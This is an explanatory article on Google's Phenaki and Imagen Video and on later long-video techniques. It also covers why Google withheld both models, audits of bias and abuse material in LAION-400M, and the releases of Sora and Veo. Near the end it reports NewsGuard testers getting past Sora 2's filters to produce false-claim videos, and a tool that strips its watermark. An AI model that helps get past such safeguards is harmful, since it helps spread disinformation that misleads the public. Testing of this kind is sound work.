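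It is easier to defend the narrower claim that Phenaki was new in combining continuous video, prompts that change along the way and an unrestricted choice of subject. StoryGAN, a system from 2019, already turned a story into pictures, one for each sentence, but it produced separate cartoon stills. Long videos also predated Phenaki. Pan and Wang (2026) describe in *BioVid* how TATS, from April 2022, generated videos much longer than its training clips by sliding a window forward. NUWA-Infinity supported videos of variable size, and Video Diffusion Models could extend a clip from its own frames, though slowly. The conference version of the Phenaki paper cites TATS and several other video generators missing from the October text, and describes most earlier work as limited to narrow subjects or short clips.

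No standard test of that combination existed at the time. *StoryBench* (2023) introduced one that gives a model a series of prompts and a duration for each. In the easiest task, the model continues a real video with one new action, and in the hardest, it generates the whole story from text. StoryBench also includes guidelines for human raters, because the automatic metrics were still not good enough.

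### Joining Phenaki to Imagen Video

At a press event in New York on 2 November 2022, Google presented a video made with both systems. Dean (2022) described it in *3 ways AI is scaling helpful technologies worldwide* as the first super-resolution video the company had shared. Phenaki generated the story, and Imagen Video's super-resolution models enlarged it from 128 × 128 to 512 × 512 pixels, according to Google's notes for the press. For each part of the story, Imagen Video received both the footage and the prompt that produced it.

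The 45-second demonstration followed a blue balloon around a park until it met a giraffe, while the prompts appeared on a screen alongside. Gizmodo's *Generative AI Videos That Actually Sort of Make Sense* called the result "somewhat coherent" but a marked improvement on earlier examples. Douglas Eck, a principal scientist at Google Brain, told the audience that it was "surprisingly hard" to make video both sharp and consistent over time.

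Dividing the work avoided the difficulty but did not solve it. Imagen Video multiplied the number of pixels by 16, but a balloon that changed shape in Phenaki's version would still change shape in the enlarged one.

### What later systems kept and changed

Causal tokenization stayed in use longer than the rest of Phenaki's design. MAGVIT-v2, a Google tokenizer from 2023, also encodes the first frame independently and looks only backwards in time, but it uses convolutions instead of C-ViViT's transformers. Google's VideoPoet used MAGVIT-v2 and makes longer videos much as Phenaki did, by predicting each short segment from the one before.

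Phenaki can generate a video of any length, but the user sets that length by supplying prompts and asking for more passes, and the model never learns when an action is over. Pan and Wang wanted their model, BioVid, to stop by itself, so they went back to encoding frames one at a time and added an "end" token that the model can produce after any frame. They trained it on clips of people drinking. On 94 clips held back from training, the lengths of its videos differed from the real distribution by an average of 1.24 frames, against 6 to 7 frames for models with a fixed length close to the average. This covers only one action, so it demonstrates the idea more than it offers a general solution.

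Changing the prompt partway through has proved harder to get right. Many recent models generate video in short chunks and keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results (keys and values) from earlier frames so that they don't have to be computed again. *LongLive* (2025) points out that information from the prompt enters these results at every layer, so the cache fills up with the old prompt and the model may not follow the new one. Emptying the cache makes the model follow the new prompt, but the picture jumps. LongLive instead keeps the existing frames and recomputes their cache under the new prompt.

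Phenaki did something similar on every pass. C-ViViT did not take text as input, and the transformer started afresh each time with the current prompt as its only text. Anything from an earlier prompt could carry over only through the frames already generated, as the teddy bear did. This design gave Phenaki a very short memory and required a lot of repeated computation.

Recomputing the cache helps less than LongLive's own examples suggest. *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2026) tested 100 prompt changes, each halfway through a ten-second video, and used a vision-language model to judge whether the change appeared. With LongLive, 25 percent of the changes took effect within about 1.5 seconds and 64 percent never did. With Self Forcing, which keeps its cache without recomputing it, the figures were 16 and 80 percent. The test comes from researchers with a competing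 method and allowed only five seconds for a change to appear, but errors by the judge alone are unlikely to explain such high failure rates.

Other work from 2026 tries to make the change cheaper or more selective. *SWIFT* (2026) adds a small set of entries to the cache that represent the difference between the two prompts, and leaves the rest alone. *Advancing Narrative Long Video Generation via Training-Free Identity-Aware Memory* (2026) blends old and new keys and values gradually:

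K = (1 − α)K_old + αK_new, V = (1 − α)V_old + αV_new

With α at 0.25, three quarters of the mixture still comes from the old prompt. Small edits get a short transition, and large changes in the story get a longer one. The same system checks finished frames and stores those that show a character reliably, so it can bring the character back after an absence. *The Old Scene Lives in the Cache* (2026) handles a change of background by replacing the part of the cache that describes the old scene and keeping the part that describes the subject, so a person can move from a street to a beach and still look like the same person.

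Google has also lengthened the memory of its own models. Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, from August 2026, can continue a scene using up to 10 seconds of earlier footage, while previous models used only the final second, according to Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. Those previous models used little more footage than Phenaki did in 2022, while the new one can use 16 times as much as Phenaki. Users can give a new prompt for each 10-second extension, up to a total of 40 seconds. That is a third of the length of Phenaki's two-minute story, but the standard resolution is 720p, and users can enlarge the result to 4K.

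## Why Google withheld both systems, and how Sora and later models were released

Google now offers video generation to the public, but in October 2022 it withheld both Imagen Video and Phenaki, and both teams explained why in writing.

### The reasons Google's researchers gave

On Imagen Video's project page, Ho and colleagues warned that people could use such a model to make "fake, hateful, explicit or harmful content". They had filtered prompts and finished videos in internal trials, and said that filters could catch much of the explicit and violent material but that social biases and stereotypes were harder to detect. They acknowledged that Imagen Video and its text encoder had been trained on "problematic data". They withheld the model and its source code "until these concerns are mitigated", but did not define what would count as mitigation.

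Villegas and colleagues feared that a system as easy to use as Phenaki would help people produce and spread malicious fakes, and considered videos of someone made without their consent or knowledge particularly harmful. They acknowledged that viewers could still tell Phenaki's output from real footage, but thought a specific set of samples might already be indistinguishable from it. They did not release the models, code, data or an interactive demo. They wanted to understand filtering better and measure the biases in Phenaki's videos before a release.

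Their other concern was LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs that both Google systems trained on. Villegas and colleagues knew that it contained violence, pornography and gore, and said that their main datasets had very little of this. They still added LAION-400M, and saw better results. A newer version of Phenaki, already in training, used data chosen to minimise such content.

Some press reports applied statements from Google Research's *Imagen*, the web page for the image generator of May 2022, to Imagen Video. Stuff (2022), a South African technology site, quoted the Imagen Video researchers as saying that the risks of misuse "raise concerns regarding responsible open-sourcing of code and demos", a sentence that comes from the *Imagen* page. TechRadar's *Google's new AI lets you turn words into HD videos* also applied that page's line about harmful stereotypes to Imagen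 Video.

In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues promised to look for a way to release their model that would balance the value of outside audits against the risks of unrestricted access. Neither video team's statement mentions outside audits.

Like Google, Meta kept its model private, though it said it aimed to open the system to the public eventually. Meta AI planned a demo of Make-A-Video, and Singer and colleagues put a sign-up form on the project's website, which both Stuff and TechRadar contrasted with Google's refusal. The form only recorded interest in "any future releases" and did not give anyone access. Meta also put a watermark on every clip. A Meta representative told the art magazine Hyperallergic that the watermark was a response to the risk of disinformation (*Meta Launched an AI Video Generator, and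 It's Creepy*).

### What auditors found in LAION-400M

LAION, a German non-profit, released the collection in 2021. It consists of links to web images, each with its alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. Software gathered the pairs from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and kept those that CLIP scored as a match between text and image.

Within weeks, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) published an audit, *Multimodal datasets*. They typed ordinary words into the collection's search tool and got pornography, including images of rape, especially for words connected with women. Because the search tool might have been at fault, they also counted entries directly. They took every caption containing a given word and checked whether the caption or web address included any of seven terms such as "porn" or "sex".

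| Word in the caption | Captions found | Share with an explicit term | Share of those that LAION's own filter marked as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 9.9% |

The seven terms included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses, so the third column probably overstates the amount of pornography. Even so, the gap between the last two columns is large. LAION had estimated that less than 1 percent of the whole collection was unsafe, and Birhane and colleagues concluded that its filter was unreliable.

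In a later audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran 3.2 million of the captions through an automatic hate-speech classifier, which rated up to 0.6 percent of them as hateful. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 2.5 million hateful captions, if the classifier was right. The rate was higher in LAION-2B, a larger successor. They also found that removing unsafe images left some hateful text behind, because an offensive caption can accompany a harmless picture.

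The most complete audit of LAION-400M helps to explain why Google's researchers found bias harder to filter than violence. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in the dataset's images. In images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, the share of people who appeared Middle Eastern was 206 percent higher than in the whole dataset, or about triple. The share who appeared Black was 51 percent higher, and the share who appeared white was 22 percent lower.

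A filter that checks items one at a time can reject a violent picture, but it can miss the bias in these figures. That bias lies in the proportions, and each picture may be unobjectionable on its own.

Models learn those proportions. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and calculated how often each appeared with pictures of women rather than men. Those frequencies alone predicted 60 to 70 percent of the variation in gender bias in versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M and in the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on similar data. Their results on how ethnic bias passes from data to models were inconclusive. Nobody outside Google could run such a test on Imagen Video or Phenaki.

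In December 2023, after Google's decision, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported known child abuse images in LAION-5B, a successor to LAION-400M with more than five billion entries. Researchers found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and, as a precaution, LAION-400M. Eight months later it released a cleaned dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

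### The case for and against withholding

In small internal tests, Saharia and colleagues at Google had found that Imagen, a closely related image generator, tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions with Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at depicting people than other subjects. Raters judged its pictures more realistic than real photographs just over 39 percent of the time, and about 44 percent when the test left out pictures of people. Imagen Video used the same text encoder and also trained on LAION-400M, so similar faults were likely.

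The filters were a further reason for caution. Ho and colleagues described them in a sentence or two and published no failure rates. A company can improve the filters on a website or shut the site down, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. This is a good argument against publishing the models, but a weaker one against offering a restricted demo.

Withholding the systems also kept outsiders from testing their quality or safety. Birhane and colleagues made this complaint in 2023 about Google and other large companies, whose training data independent auditors could not examine. Google could have let selected researchers use the models under supervision, which would have addressed much of the complaint with little risk of misuse. Neither team explained why Google did not do this.

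Withholding the code achieved little because the papers described the methods in enough detail for others to rebuild them. Phil Wang, an independent programmer, soon published open-source versions of both designs. His versions did not include trained models, so anyone who wanted results like Google's still needed millions of captioned videos and a great deal of computing power.

Other groups later released trained models. In March 2023, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba released ModelScope, a text-to-video model with 1.7 billion parameters that anyone could download. In November 2023, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, released Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a still image. Google's decision therefore could not keep the technology from the public for long, but it could still deny misusers whatever advantage Google's much larger model had over the open ones.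 ModelScope also had the data problem, since its training data included LAION-5B.

Google's position is weakest on training data. In May 2022, Saharia and colleagues cited the 2021 audit of LAION-400M as a reason Imagen was unsuitable for public use. Five months later, several of the same researchers presented Imagen Video, which they had trained on LAION-400M despite knowing its faults, and gave problematic data as a reason for withholding the model.

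These were research systems, and a team that does not plan a release may reasonably use whatever data works best. The data problem was also fixable. The Phenaki team was already training on cleaner data, and Google later said that subsequent versions of Imagen did not use LAION datasets, according to The Verge Today (2023). Better data would have removed only one of the reasons for withholding the models, because people could still have used them to make malicious fakes.

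Commercial caution may also have played a part. In December 2022, after the success of ChatGPT, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity by keeping its own chatbot technology private. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that Google had to act more conservatively than a small startup because of the "reputational risk", as Entrepreneur reported, citing CNBC. Dean was talking about chatbots, but Google would have had similar reasons to worry about embarrassing video. This worry is consistent with Google's stated reasons, since a fake video made with a Google product would have harmed both its subject and Google.

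### Sora's design

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented Sora on 15 February 2024 with samples of up to a minute, far longer than Imagen Video's clips and far sharper than Phenaki's. Sora is a diffusion transformer, which means that a transformer removes the noise instead of a U-Net. OpenAI's technical report describes the process in outline:

1. A separate network compresses each training video in both space and time.
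2. The system cuts the compressed video into patches, each covering a small area for a short time. The patches play the part of tokens, but consist of continuous numbers instead of entries from a codebook.
3. The transformer learns to remove noise from the patches, guided by the prompt.
4. To make a new video, the system cleans a grid of pure noise and decodes the result into pixels.

The size of the starting grid determines the length and shape of the video, so a single model can produce wide, tall, short or long clips. It can also train on videos in their original proportions, without cropping them. OpenAI trained another model to write detailed captions for the training videos. A language model expands users' short prompts into similarly detailed ones.

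Long videos require much more computation in this design. At the same resolution and frame rate, a one-minute video has 12 times as many patches as a five-second one. If the model compares every patch with every other, it makes 144 (12²) times as many comparisons at each denoising step. OpenAI disclosed far less about how its system worked than Google had about its own. It did not reveal the model's size, the details of its attention layers or the contents of its training data, so outsiders cannot calculate how much computation it actually uses.

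### From testers to the public, and the end of Sora

OpenAI also delayed releasing Sora. It first gave access to "red teamers", testers who look for harmful uses, and to a group of artists, designers and film-makers. On 9 December 2024, almost ten months later, it opened a faster version to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Clips could last up to 20 seconds, a third as long as the longest samples shown in February. They carried a visible watermark by default, and metadata in the file identified them as AI-generated.

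The public version still had trouble with physics. Fortune (2024) reported that month that Sora struggled to produce plausible footage of gymnasts' complex movements.

Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025. It added sound and came with a social app where users could share videos and let others insert their likeness. OpenAI closed the Sora product on 26 April 2026 and the API, which let other companies' software use the model, on 24 September 2026. The reported reason was the cost of computing. There have been talks about reviving Sora.

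### Google's route to a public model

Google introduced the successors of Imagen Video and Phenaki to the public in stages. At a November 2022 event, it showed Imagen Video and Phenaki working together but announced only two small image demos for its AI Test Kitchen app. One, City Dreamer, let people build themed cities. VentureBeat described Google as cautious and slow to release image generators compared with OpenAI and Stability AI.

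In May 2024, 19 months after announcing Imagen Video, Google presented a new video model called Veo. People in the United States could join a waiting list to try it in Google's VideoFX tool, according to the company's *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX*. Veo 2 replaced Veo in December 2024, and Veo 3 added sound in May 2025.

The current model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, dates from November 2026. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds, and people can generate some of them for free. Google filters what users can make and watermarks the results. These safeguards are similar in kind to the prompt and video filters that the Imagen Video team tried in 2022. Google's researchers had asked for the concerns to be "mitigated", which requires less than solving them.

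### How the fears of 2022 turned out

Tests of Sora 2 suggest that the concern about filters was justified. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims circulating online and got convincing videos for 16 of them. NewsGuard also found that a free online tool could remove the visible watermark. Because the testers were deliberately trying to get false claims past the filters, the results show that a determined user could usually succeed, but not how often ordinary users made such videos or whether anyone believed them. The filters in Google's 2022 trials dealt mainly with explicit and violent scenes, which are easier to recognise than a false news report whose pictures look harmless.

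The Phenaki team's worry about consent also proved well founded. Users needed permission to insert a living person through Sora 2's likeness feature, but OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures. Users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and in October 2025, a little over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI blocked depictions of King at his estate's request. It said representatives of other historical figures could request the same. Families therefore had to find out about the videos and object, usually after the videos had spread.
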